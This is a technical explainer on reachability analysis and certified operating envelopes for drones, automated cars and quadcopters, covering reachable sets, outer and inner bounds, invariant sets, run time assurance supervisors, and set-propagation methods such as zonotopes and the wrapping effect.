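# Bounding what a multi-agent system can do from its hardware limits: reachable sets and certified operating envelopes

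## What a reachable set is and what it can prove

A reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from a given start within a given time. Engineers compute these sets to show that a machine cannot do a particular harm. If no state in the set is harmful, and the description of the machine is right, the harm cannot happen. When that description rests only on physical limits, such as thrust, top speed, battery charge and radio range, the conclusion holds for any software the machine might run.

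Suppose an inspector has to approve a flight by twenty drones near a crowd, and wants to know whether any drone could reach the crowd within ten seconds, whatever its software does. Reading the code will not settle this, because the code may contain a large neural network, it may change with the next update, or an intruder may replace it. The drones' physical limits give a partial answer. If each drone flies at most 15 metres per second through the air, and the wind blows at no more than 5 metres per second, then no drone can end up more than 200 metres from where it started in ten seconds. A crowd 250 metres away is therefore out of reach. This calculation can't show whether a drone could reach a crowd 150 metres away, because it ignores the time a drone needs to gather speed. A drone that accelerates slowly from a hover might not get that far.

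Control theorists worked on problems of this kind first. In 1971, Bertsekas and Rhodes wrote about "target tubes", moving regions inside which a controller tries to hold a system despite disturbances. The theory of differential games, in which two players with opposed aims steer one system, made it possible to treat the wind or another aircraft as an opponent. Computer scientists came to these problems through model checking, which is automatic proof that a circuit or program meets a requirement. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) dates the start of model checking research to the early 1980s. In the 1990s researchers extended it to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, and the first tools for nontrivial continuous motion followed in the early 2000s. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight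 envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

### States, inputs and horizons

An agent is one autonomous machine or program that senses, decides and acts. Its state, written $x$, is the list of numbers that fixes its condition at a moment. A drone needs at least three numbers for position and three for velocity, so the joint state of twenty drones has at least 120. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes:

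$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), \qquad u(t) \in \mathcal{U}, \quad w(t) \in \mathcal{W}.$$

The input $u$ is whatever the controller commands, and it is admissible if it lies in the set $\mathcal{U}$. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the limits of the real actuators fix $\mathcal{U}$ in advance. The disturbance $w$ is an influence the agent does not choose, such as wind, and the analyst assumes only that it stays within $\mathcal{W}$. The analysis assigns no probabilities to disturbances, so a gust at the edge of $\mathcal{W}$ counts as much as still air.

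Write $\xi(t; x_0, u, w)$ for the state at time $t$ after a start at $x_0$. The forward reachable set from a set of starting states $\mathcal{X}_0$ is then

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t; x_0, u, w) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(s) \in \mathcal{U},\ w(s) \in \mathcal{W} \text{ for all } s \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

This is the set for one exact moment. A drone could cross the crowd after seven seconds and be well past it after ten, so the inspector needs the union of these sets over all times up to the horizon $T$, the length of time the analysis covers. Mitchell calls this union the reach tube in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*. From here on, "reachable set" means this union unless the text gives an exact time.

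The survey by Althoff, Frehse and Girard writes the equation with a single uncertain input and no separate controller. This loses nothing for the inspector's question, because if the software may do anything, a bad command and a bad gust are both mathematically just things that might happen, within a limit.

A backward reachable set starts from the other end. The analyst fixes a target, here the unsafe states $\mathcal{X}_{\text{unsafe}}$ in which a drone is over the crowd, and collects the states that lead there:

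$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}(T) = \{\, x_0 \mid \exists u\ \exists w\ \exists t \in [0,T] : \xi(t; x_0, u, w) \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{unsafe}} \,\}.$$

Mitchell proves that forward and backward reachable sets give the same answer to a question about all possible inputs. The forward set from the launch site misses the crowd exactly when the backward set from the crowd misses the launch site. The backward set is useful in practice because one computation covers every launch site the organisers might propose.

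There is a second backward set, and confusing it with $\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}$ gives badly wrong answers. It contains only the states from which no controller, however good, can be sure of avoiding the target:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}(T) = \{\, x_0 \mid \forall u\ \exists w\ \exists t \in [0,T] : \xi(t; x_0, u, w) \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{unsafe}} \,\}.$$

An example from Mitchell, with units added, shows the difference. An object moves to the right at one metre per second, and its controller can also move it up or down at up to one metre per second. A wall four metres tall stands ahead. If the object starts three metres in front of the wall's middle, it has three seconds to move the two metres needed to clear the edge, which is enough time to move three. The starting point is therefore outside $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$, a wedge that extends two metres out from the wall, but it is inside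 $\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}$ because a controller that flies straight on hits the wall. If the wall were eight metres tall, the wedge would extend four metres, and an object starting from the same point would hit the wall however it steered. An inspector who distrusts the software needs $\mathcal{B}_{\text{can}}$, while the designer of a rescue system needs $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$ to find the last moment at which rescue still works.

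*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart horizontally and one of them is treated as the disturbance. The paper assumes that the disturbance can respond instantly to whatever the controller does. Wind does not respond to a controller, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for the chosen command, and the guarantee has to cover that gust.

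Authors use "minimal" and "maximal" backward reachable set inconsistently, for definitions that differ in who moves first. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) avoids this confusion by naming its sets after the order of "for all" and "there exists" in their definitions.

Real drones also switch between modes such as take-off, cruise, return and landing, each with its own dynamics, which makes them hybrid systems. They are usually modelled as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite list of modes, an equation of motion for each, "guard" conditions under which a switch may occur, and "reset" rules for any sudden change in the state during a switch. Most reachability tools let the automaton either switch or carry on when it meets a guard, so they must follow both branches, and the number of sets to track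 can grow very quickly. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, cites a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems with three or more state variables, even when the velocity within each region is constant, so no algorithm can settle every such case.

### Outer and inner bounds

Since exact reachable sets are mostly out of the question, analysts compute approximations with a guaranteed direction of error. An outer bound $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ is certain to contain the true set, and this is enough for a proof of safety:

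$$\mathcal{R} \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{R}} \ \text{ and } \ \widehat{\mathcal{R}} \cap \mathcal{X}_{\text{unsafe}} = \emptyset \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{X}_{\text{unsafe}} = \emptyset.$$

If the outer bound touches the unsafe set, the analysis does not establish whether the system is safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the approximation added. For example, Chen and Sankaranarayanan computed the possible blood glucose levels of a patient over 24 hours under two versions of an automatic insulin controller. For one version, the outer bound stayed below 260 milligrams per decilitre, which proves that the modelled patient never exceeds that level during those 24 hours. For the other version, the analysis could not establish the limit. The second controller may be dangerous, or it may be safe but hard to analyse. The computation does not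 settle which, and it does not give engineers an example of the patient exceeding the limit that they could study.

An inner bound is guaranteed to lie within the true set, so the system can reach every state in it. If it overlaps the unsafe set, the safety claim is false. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) notes that the gap between the inner and outer bounds also measures how loose the outer one is. Suppose a better calculation for the inspector's drones gives an outer radius of 180 metres and an inner radius of 140 metres. A crowd at 200 metres is safe, and a crowd at 120 metres is within reach. Whether the drones can reach a crowd at 160 metres is unknown, though more computing might settle it.

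The inner bound shows that some admissible sequence of commands, perhaps with a helpful wind, takes a drone to the crowd, but not that the installed software would ever issue those commands. If the inspector asked about all possible software, the bound is still a refutation, though an operator with well-understood software could fairly reply that the inspector asked for too much.

Whether the analyst needs an outer or an inner bound also depends on what the target represents. If the target is a set of unsafe states, the backward set needs an outer bound, so that no dangerous starting state is left out. If the target is a goal, such as a landing pad, the backward set contains the states from which some controller can reach it despite the worst wind, and Wetzlinger and Althoff require an inner bound. An outer bound would include states from which the drone cannot be sure of reaching the pad.

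Testing and simulation, by contrast, sample behaviours one at a time. A single run that ends over the crowd disproves safety and provides a concrete case to examine, but no number of safe runs proves it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small hybrid automaton with four modes and three continuous variables 5,000 times, with random starts and disturbances. Only 6 runs entered one particular mode. If that is the true rate, 500 runs would have about a 55% chance of missing that mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

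Falsification tools score each test run by how close it came to the unsafe set and then search for runs that come closer, rather than sampling blindly. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say such tools have had more success in industry than the methods that aim at proof. They are good at finding faults, but the inspector wants to know that there are none, which requires bounding the whole reachable set.

### Guarantees without a time limit

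Everything so far stops at the horizon. A proof for ten seconds leaves the eleventh uncovered, and simply extending the horizon makes the set larger and the computation longer. Invariant sets avoid the clock altogether. A set $\mathcal{S}$ is invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves:

$$x(t_0) \in \mathcal{S} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x(t) \in \mathcal{S} \ \text{ for all } t \geq t_0.$$

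If $\mathcal{S}$ also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for as long as the model holds. A finite check can establish this because the state can leave the set only by crossing its boundary. Under mild conditions, it is enough to verify that the motion at every boundary point is directed inward or along the boundary, a test that does not involve time.

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, and suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most one metre per second squared. The condition $v^2 \leq 2d$ is invariant if the car brakes fully whenever it reaches the limit. At 50 metres, the limit is 10 metres per second. Under full braking from that speed, $v^2$ and $2d$ shrink at the same rate, so the car stays at the limit and reaches the wall at zero speed. "Has not hit the wall" is not an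 invariant condition, because a car two feet away at 100 miles per hour satisfies it but cannot avoid crashing. In this example, the states that satisfy $v^2 \leq 2d$ form the viability kernel, the largest set within which some admissible controller can keep the system safe forever. If the car is outside this set and has not yet crashed, no braking can prevent the crash.

Whether a set is invariant depends on both the system and its controller. The car stays in the set only if something applies the brakes in time. A drone running arbitrary software can fly in one direction until its battery is empty, so a region that contains it under every possible controller must extend at least as far as its remaining range. This is why a bound based on hardware alone nearly always covers only a short time horizon.

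An analyst can combine the two ideas by following a recovery manoeuvre for a few seconds and checking that it ends in a known invariant set, such as a vehicle at rest, a fixed-wing aircraft in a clear loiter circle or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The proof over a finite time then extends to all later times. Stored energy limits which end points qualify. If the state includes battery charge, a landed drone is at rest but a hovering one is not, because its charge keeps falling.

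### Hardware, closed-loop and enforced envelopes

How much an operating envelope excludes depends on what the inspector agrees to trust. The **hardware envelope** is the outer bound that holds for every possible controller, so it requires no assumptions about the software. It does require a correct model of the dynamics and correct actuator limits, disturbance bounds and starting states. Because it must cover every controller, it is large. For road vehicles, *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) notes that reachability methods built on conservative assumptions often overestimate risk and make driving overly cautious.

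Analysts can shrink the envelope by adding an assumption about behaviour. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first computes all the space that another car could occupy, then removes the behaviours that would break a no-passing sign. The resulting envelope is smaller, but it guarantees nothing about a driver who ignores the sign. Any narrowing of a hardware envelope depends on an added assumption in the same way, although the assumption is not always so easy to spot.

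The **closed-loop envelope** assumes the most about control. It takes one known controller $\kappa$, so that $u = \kappa(x)$, and leaves only the disturbance and the starting state uncertain. The insulin analysis was of this kind. Such an envelope can be far smaller than the hardware envelope, but the inspector must also trust that the machine's sensors err no more than the analysis allowed. The machine must also run exactly the code the analyst examined, so a software update requires a new analysis.

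For the **enforced envelope**, a trusted supervisor sits between the main controller and the motors, an arrangement engineers call run time assurance. The supervisor passes commands through while the state is safe and overrides them near the edge of a region in which it can keep the system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic ground-collision system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need a model of what an unconscious pilot would do. Similarly, a supervisor's guarantee holds for any main controller, including updated versions. It does depend on the supervisor's code, state estimate, recovery manoeuvre and command over the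 actuators, and on the model of the dynamics. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant deviation of the real system from its model invalidates the guarantee.

An enforced envelope can be no larger than the region that the supervisor can certify for its own recovery controller, which limits how much freedom the untrusted controller gets. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this limit and tries to relax it for mobile robots by switching among several trusted controllers as circumstances change. No controller can make the motors exceed their physical limits, so the hardware envelope still confines the drones if the supervisor fails, provided the envelope is based on the correct limits.

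## From motor, battery and wind limits to a bound on one agent

A hardware envelope has to hold for every controller, and nobody can list every controller. Analysts get round this by leaving the controller out of the model and keeping only the admissible set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every command that any program could give. The equation of motion then becomes a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible rates of change at each state, where an ordinary differential equation gives only one:

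$$\dot{x}(t) \in F(x(t)), \qquad F(x) = \{\, f(x,u,w) \mid u \in \mathcal{U},\ w \in \mathcal{W} \,\}.$$

Every flight that any software could produce, in any wind within the assumed bound, is a solution of this inclusion.

Replacing $F$ in the inclusion with a larger set is a safe simplification, because every old solution is still a solution and the result is still an outer bound. For example, an analyst can model a quadcopter as a point that can accelerate in any direction immediately. A real quadcopter must tilt first, but the point can do everything the quadcopter can. Leaving out something the machine can do, such as diving, is unsafe because the computed set may then miss states the machine can reach.

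*Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mayya, 2016) shows how to find the boundary of a reachable set without trying every input, for wheeled robots with limits on speed and turning rate. A robot that arrives at the boundary must have taken a fastest route there, since otherwise it could have got farther in the same time. The set therefore consists of all positions whose minimum travel time is at most $t$. The fastest routes are often simple. For a car that moves forward at constant speed with a limited turning rate, Mayya cites a result by Cockayne and Hall that a single change of steering command is enough to reach any point on the boundary.

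### Speed and acceleration

Take a drone with a top speed of $V = 10$ metres per second and a greatest acceleration of $A = 5$ metres per second squared, flying level in still air. If it starts from rest, its speed after $t$ seconds is at most $At$, until it reaches $V$ at $t = V/A = 2$ seconds. Adding up the distance gives the radius of the circle it cannot leave:

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}At^2, & t \le V/A, \\[4pt] Vt - \dfrac{V^2}{2A}, & t > V/A. \end{cases}$$

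This gives a radius of 30 metres at 4 seconds and 90 metres at 10 seconds, compared with 40 and 100 from top speed alone. Once the drone has had time to reach top speed, the acceleration limit reduces the radius by a constant 10 metres, so it matters most over short horizons. Over one second, it cuts the radius from 10 metres to 2.5.

Suppose the drone is already flying at 10 metres per second when the clock starts. If it holds that speed, it is 40 metres ahead after 4 seconds. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 2 seconds, 10 metres ahead, then reverses and is back at its starting point at 4 seconds. So at 4 seconds it is between 0 and 40 metres ahead along its original line of flight. It has no sideways speed at the start, so the from-rest formula applies in that direction and gives at most 30 metres to either side.

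The resulting rectangle is an outer bound, but it includes points the drone cannot reach. Its far corners are 50 metres from the start, and a drone limited to 10 metres per second can travel at most 40 metres in 4 seconds. Keeping only the part of the rectangle within 40 metres of the start removes those corners. The trimmed shape is still an outer bound because the true reachable set lies inside both the rectangle and the 40-metre circle.

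Uncertainty about the drone's starting position or velocity makes the reachable set larger. If the inspector knows the starting position only to within 2 metres, every distance bound grows by 2 metres. If the starting velocity is unknown, the bound at 4 seconds is 40 metres in every direction, and the acceleration limit no longer reduces it.

### Wind, gravity and the battery

The drone's top speed is relative to the air, so wind can carry it farther than its motors alone. A wind of up to 5 metres per second can add up to 20 metres in 4 seconds. This assumes that a gust moves the drone at full wind speed from the first instant. A heavy drone would take a moment to pick up speed, so the assumption overestimates the distance, which is safe for an upper bound.

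| Horizon | Top speed only | Top speed and acceleration, from rest | With wind of up to 5 m/s added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 40 m | 30 m | 50 m |
| 10 s | 100 m | 90 m | 140 m |

All of these figures are for level flight. Gravity is a second force that the motors don't supply, and software can use it by letting the drone lose height. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that starts at 10 metres per second and drops 40 metres with its motors off reaches nearly 30 metres per second. It can then pull out of the dive and turn much of that speed into horizontal motion. Air resistance would lower the speed reached in the dive, and running the motors could raise it.

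The acceleration limit has the same weakness. To hold its height while accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared, a drone needs enough thrust to accelerate its own mass at about 11 metres per second squared, because most of the thrust holds it up. If it lets itself fall, it can point nearly all of that thrust sideways. A bound that covers dives must therefore include height in the state, allow full thrust in any direction, and use a top speed that holds in a dive. The problem is smaller at low heights. From 5 metres up, the same motors-off calculation gives a speed of about 14 metres per second.

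Battery energy bounds the total distance, and here it is easy to use the wrong number. Let $E$ be the energy in the battery, $P(v)$ the power needed to fly at airspeed $v$, and $w$ the tailwind. The distance bound is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{E}{e_{\min}}, \qquad e_{\min} = \min_{v,\,w} \frac{P(v)}{v + w},$$

where $e_{\min}$ is the lowest energy per metre that the drone could achieve at any speed and in any wind within the bound. Suppose the battery holds 180 kilojoules and a typical flight uses 60 joules per metre. The typical range is then 3 kilometres. But if the drone needs only 320 watts at 8 metres per second, it uses 40 joules per metre at that speed and can fly 4.5 kilometres. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, it covers 13 metres of ground each second for the same power, about 25 joules per metre, and the range is over 7 kilometres. A slower airspeed might be cheaper still in that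 wind, which is why the formula takes the minimum over all speeds. An inspector who used the typical figure would wrongly conclude that a crowd 5 kilometres downwind was out of reach.

For the same reason, $E$ should be the most the battery could hold, including any reserve that the software normally keeps for landing. The bound also has to include the distance the drone could travel while falling after its battery runs out. A drone that loses power at a height of 40 metres takes almost 3 seconds to come down and, at 10 metres per second, travels nearly another 30 metres, not counting wind drift. The energy bound doesn't matter over a 10-second horizon, because the drone cannot drain its battery in that time. It becomes useful for working out where the drone could be by the end of the day.

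### Sensing range and reaction delay

Speed, acceleration and energy limit where a drone can go, but sensing range and reaction delay don't, since a drone with no working sensors can still fly anywhere its motors will take it. If the envelope has to hold for any software, it shouldn't be shrunk to account for the half second the drone needs to notice a crowd before flying towards it, because the program may have had the crowd's coordinates from the start.

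Sensors and delays do limit what a drone can avoid. If $\tau$ is the delay between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking effect, the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = V\tau + \frac{V^2}{2A}.$$

With a delay of half a second, the example drone covers 5 metres before it begins to brake and 10 more while braking. If its sensor has a range of only 12 metres, the drone cannot stop in time for an obstacle it detects at top speed, although it might still steer round it. To stop within 12 metres, it must fly no faster than about 8.7 metres per second.

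Some of this delay comes from how often the controller updates its commands. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) considers a quadrotor that reads its state ten times a second and flies at up to 5 metres per second, so it can travel about half a metre between readings.

Losing a radio link causes a longer delay. In Mayya's experiments, a central computer sends each robot its velocity commands. A robot can safely stop whenever the signal drops, but frequent stops make its motion jerky. Mayya instead lets the robot continue with its last command for as long as its path stays clear of everywhere its neighbours could have reached. The central computer calculates this "safe time" in advance and sends it with each command, so a robot that loses contact already has it. The robot's own path is known because it keeps repeating one command,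 but its neighbours might do anything within their limits, so the calculation needs reachable sets for them. Mayya encloses these sets in ellipses, which are slightly larger than the sets but make it quick to check for an overlap.

### Predicting other road users

Developers of automated cars face the same problem with other vehicles, because they can't know what the other drivers intend. They use set-based prediction, in which the automated car computes all the space another vehicle could occupy over the next few seconds and plans a path that avoids it.

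The traffic example in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* starts with a car travelling at about 30 m/s, with its position known to within 0.1 m and its velocity to within 0.1 m/s in each direction. The car can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, at up to 9 m/s² to either side. After one second, it is between 25.3 and 34.7 m ahead and up to 4.7 m to either side. Treating the two directions separately is generous, because it allows full braking and full swerving at once, a combined acceleration of nearly 13 m/s².

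The road in this example has two lanes, each four metres wide, so a car that can move 4.7 metres sideways in a second can cross a whole lane in that time. If automated cars had to avoid every position that another car could physically reach, they could hardly ever pass oncoming traffic on an ordinary road. This is a good practical reason to add traffic rules to the prediction.

The simple way to add them is to delete the places where the car is not allowed to be, such as the verge, or the opposite lane beyond a no-passing sign. The paper also removes states in which the car is still in a legal position but moving towards the verge too fast to stop in time. The algorithm tracks which starting states and acceleration commands lead to each part of the reachable set, and removes those that are certain to cause a violation at some point during the second. The remaining set still contains every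 legal manoeuvre and is smaller than the one the simple method leaves.

The smaller set still holds only if the other driver obeys traffic rules. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) makes the same assumption, computing the reachable set of each surrounding vehicle from its largest and smallest inputs "while adhering to traffic rules". However, *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) notes that another vehicle may cut in illegally and make it impossible to keep a safe distance at all times. Its planner therefore heavily penalizes violations of that distance instead of forbidding them, since otherwise it might find no plan after a cut-in.

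Cars that are out of sight are harder to predict because there is no measured state to start from. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, place a virtual vehicle at each relevant edge of what the sensors can see. They give it a range of positions along the edge, a range of headings, and speeds from zero to 110% of the speed limit. They then intersect two outer bounds on where the vehicle can be. The first comes from tyre grip. After time $t$, a car with starting velocity $v_0$ lies within a circle of radius $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ centred on the point $v_0 t$ ahead, with $a$ set to 10 metres per second squared. The second assumes that the vehicle follows its lane and does not exceed the maximum speed.

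In one simulation, the automated car approaches a T-junction where a container hides traffic on the main road, which has a speed limit of 14 metres per second. If the planner considers only visible vehicles, the automated car keeps its speed, detects the other car too late, and cannot avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts. With the virtual vehicle included, the automated car slows down in time and stops to give way. If no other car had appeared, it could have slowed to about 2.4 metres per second and carried on. The simulations assumed perfect perception within 50 metres.

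Much of the improvement over a purely physical bound comes from assumptions about drivers. In the 2.25 seconds that the simulation looks ahead, a hidden car starting at the assumed maximum speed of 15.4 metres per second could travel about 60 metres if tyre grip were the only limit, but only about 35 if it never exceeds that maximum. Orzechowski and colleagues also leave out hidden vehicles in lanes that don't have right of way. They say this is to exclude states that are physically impossible or in which a crash would not be the automated car's fault. That may be a sensible standard for a manufacturer, but it doesn't show that a crash can't happen. The drone inspector can't use that standard, because an intruder who has replaced a drone's software has no reason to obey traffic rules.

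Earlier observations can also shrink the set, with less reliance on good behaviour. If the automated car had a clear view of a stretch of road a second ago and saw nothing there, a vehicle that is hidden now cannot have come from that stretch. Orzechowski and colleagues noticed that their method ignored this evidence and slowed the car more than necessary when a passing vehicle briefly blocked the view. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) keeps a possible hidden state only if the vehicle could have reached it without being seen in the earlier views. Its path must also fit the map and the limits on how that class of vehicle can move. Ruling out states this way still requires assumptions about the map and the sensors, but it doesn't require trusting the hidden driver.

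### Flight envelopes of quadcopters

The example drone can immediately accelerate in any direction, whereas a real quadcopter has to tilt first. Measurements suggest that ignoring this makes the bound only slightly less accurate. Kaffa (2023), in *Safe Flight Envelope Prediction and Experimental Validation of Multirotor UAV*, computed how far a small quadcopter can pitch from a level hover. With its battery in the central position, it can pitch 47 degrees in 0.1 seconds and 275 degrees in 0.2 seconds. The example drone needs to tilt only about 27 degrees to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared in level flight. Even if tilting and steadying took 0.2 seconds, leaving that time out would add at most 2 metres to the bound.

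How quickly the motors change speed mattered much more in Kaffa's results. Including the motors' lag in changing speed made the area of the reachable set, measured in pitch angle and pitch rate, about 85% smaller at 0.1 seconds than if the motors could respond instantly. The lag reduced the quadcopter's greatest pitch angle at that time from 118 degrees to 47. Moving the battery to its most forward position increased the quadcopter's resistance to rotation and reduced the area by about 65%.

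Kaffa then flew the quadcopter indoors above a net, with full pitch-up and pitch-down commands. On average, the model underestimated the pitch angle after 0.1 seconds by 44% for pitch-up manoeuvres and 27% for pitch-down ones. The flights began with the nose already slightly up, which explains part of the gap for the pitch-up manoeuvres. The motors also responded more than twice as fast as in the model, which Kaffa had fitted to data from gentler flying. With faster motors in the model, the average errors fell to about 14% and 15%. The new motor figures came from the same flights used to test the model, so this improvement is weaker evidence of its accuracy than a test on new flights would be.

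Ignoring motor lag makes the outer bound too large but still safe, while assuming too long a lag excludes motion that the machine can perform. An analyst who includes the lag should therefore use the fastest response the motors could have, just as the battery calculation uses the lowest energy per metre.

Kaffa's sets also exclude wind and sideways rotation, and the model is valid only near hover, at speeds below about 2 to 5 metres per second. The sets were built to describe a safe flight envelope, which in this field usually means the states that an aircraft can reach from steady flight and also return from within a set time. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) uses the same definition. Returning can take much longer than leaving, and Kaffa's quadcopter needed up to 0.7 seconds to get back to hover from states it had reached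 in 0.1 seconds. But the inspector needs the whole forward set, including the states from which the drone cannot recover.

Both works estimate the envelope by simulating many random flights and drawing a boundary around where they end. Kaffa used 1,000 flights for each set. Simulation takes much less computation than solving for the exact boundary. On a simple system with a known answer, Kaffa's estimates came within a few per cent of the true area. But random flights can miss the most extreme states, so a boundary drawn around them isn't a certified outer bound.

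The 2014 quadrotor study computed inner and outer bounds on the set of starting states from which a controller could keep the tilt within 45 degrees and the speed within 5 metres per second for two seconds. Its model of the quadrotor had twelve state variables. The algorithm built the inner bound one corner at a time, with up to 3,000 corners, and the outer bound one face at a time. Each corner took about 3 seconds to compute and each face about 5, so the most detailed inner bound would have taken around two and a half hours.

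## How reachable sets are computed

The bounds on the example drone came from adding distances by hand, which works for a point that can accelerate in any direction. A model with twelve coupled state variables needs a computer, and analysts mostly use one of two families of methods. In set propagation, the computer moves the whole set of starting states forward in short time steps. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it starts from the target and calculates, for every state, how close the system could come to the target in the time left.

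### Moving a set forward in time

A computer can't store infinitely many states one by one, so set propagation needs a compact description of a set. The simplest is a box, which gives a range for each state variable. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope that the computer stores as a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \ \Big|\ -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\Big\}.$$

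A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. In twelve dimensions it has 4,096 corners, but its center and twelve generators are enough to describe it.

Suppose the example drone is close to a hover and moves along one line with an acceleration of at most 5 metres per second squared. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. If the inspector knows the drone's position to within 1 metre and its velocity to within 1 metre per second, the starting box is centred on $(0,0)$ and has generators $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with position written first and velocity second.

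For a one-second step, the computer first moves every state as if the motors did nothing. Each drone keeps its velocity, and its position changes by that velocity times one second, so $(1,0)$ stays the same and $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,1)$. The box becomes a parallelogram because faster drones travel farther.

Next, the computer accounts for the input. In one second, the motors can change the position by at most 2.5 metres and the velocity by at most 5 metres per second, so the computer adds $(2.5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ to the list. The drone is now within $1+1+2.5=4.5$ metres of the centre, with a speed of at most 6 metres per second. This is an outer bound that includes some impossible combinations, such as a full 2.5-metre push forwards together with a 5-metre-per-second loss of speed.

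That set is valid only at exactly one second. To cover the whole second, the computer takes the smallest convex set containing both the start and end sets, then enlarges it slightly because paths can curve outside it. For example, a ball thrown upwards lands at the height it left from, so a set drawn tightly around its start and end heights would miss the top of its flight.

The computer then repeats the step. After two seconds the list has six generators and the position bound is 13 metres, the same as the hand calculation gives ($1 + 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 5\cdot 2^2$). For any linear system, Althoff and colleagues write the step as

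$$\mathcal{S}_k = \Phi\,\mathcal{S}_{k-1} \oplus h\mathcal{W} \oplus \beta\mathcal{D}.$$

Here $\Phi$ moves the states over a step of length $h$, and $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of another. $\mathcal{W}$ covers all inputs, including commands and gusts, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a ball of radius 1. The margin $\beta$ covers what $h\mathcal{W}$ leaves out. In the example, $h\mathcal{W}$ accounts for the 5 metres per second, and $\beta$ must cover the 2.5 metres. Since $\beta$ shrinks with the square of the step length, the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step length and can be made arbitrarily small with enough computing time.

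The best way to describe a set depends on which operations the analysis needs. The table, based on the survey by Althoff and colleagues, shows how the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of state variables $n$, for sets of comparable complexity.

| Representation | Moving the set (linear map) | Adding two sets | Intersecting two sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | result is generally not a box | $n$ | $n$ |
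| Zonotope | $n^3$ | $n$ | result is generally not a zonotope |
| Polytope stored as a list of faces | $n^3$ | $2^n$ | constant |
| Constrained zonotope (extra equations on the $\alpha_i$) | $n^3$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Support function in $n$ directions | $n^3$ | $n$ | no direct formula |

Zonotopes suit linear systems well because every step moves a set and adds another to it. Intersections matter when a system switches modes or an analyst wants to enforce another limit. In the example, the velocity range extends to 11 metres per second after two seconds, so enforcing the drone's top speed of 10 means intersecting that range with the speeds the drone can reach.

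A support function describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction $\ell$:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{S}}(\ell) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \ell^{\top} x.$$

If the crowd is on one side of the launch site, the inspector may need to know only how far the reachable set extends towards it. A set moved by $\Phi$ extends as far in direction $\ell$ as the original set does in direction $\Phi^{\top}\ell$, and when sets are added, their extents in a given direction add too. In the example, the forward direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,1)$, in which the starting box extends 2. The motors add 2.5, which gives 4.5 metres again without building the whole set.

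### The wrapping effect

The list of generators grows at every step, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Replacing the set with a simpler one that contains it, such as a box, keeps the list short. But each replacement adds states that the system can't reach, and the next step carries them forward. Researchers call the accumulated excess the wrapping effect.

In the double integrator, boxes happen to give the right position range because the drone that has gone farthest is also the fastest. Althoff and colleagues call such systems monotone, meaning that larger starting values and inputs always lead to larger states. The run with the smallest starting values and inputs and the run with the largest therefore bound all the others.

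When a load swings on a cable, its position and velocity move round a circle in suitable units, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size. If each step covers an eighth of a full swing, the square turns by 45 degrees, and an upright box around it has to be about 1.41 times as wide. If the computer draws a new box around the rotated previous box at every step, the box after one swing is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the true set has returned to that square. Smaller steps make this worse, and with sixteen steps per swing the final box is about 72 times as wide.

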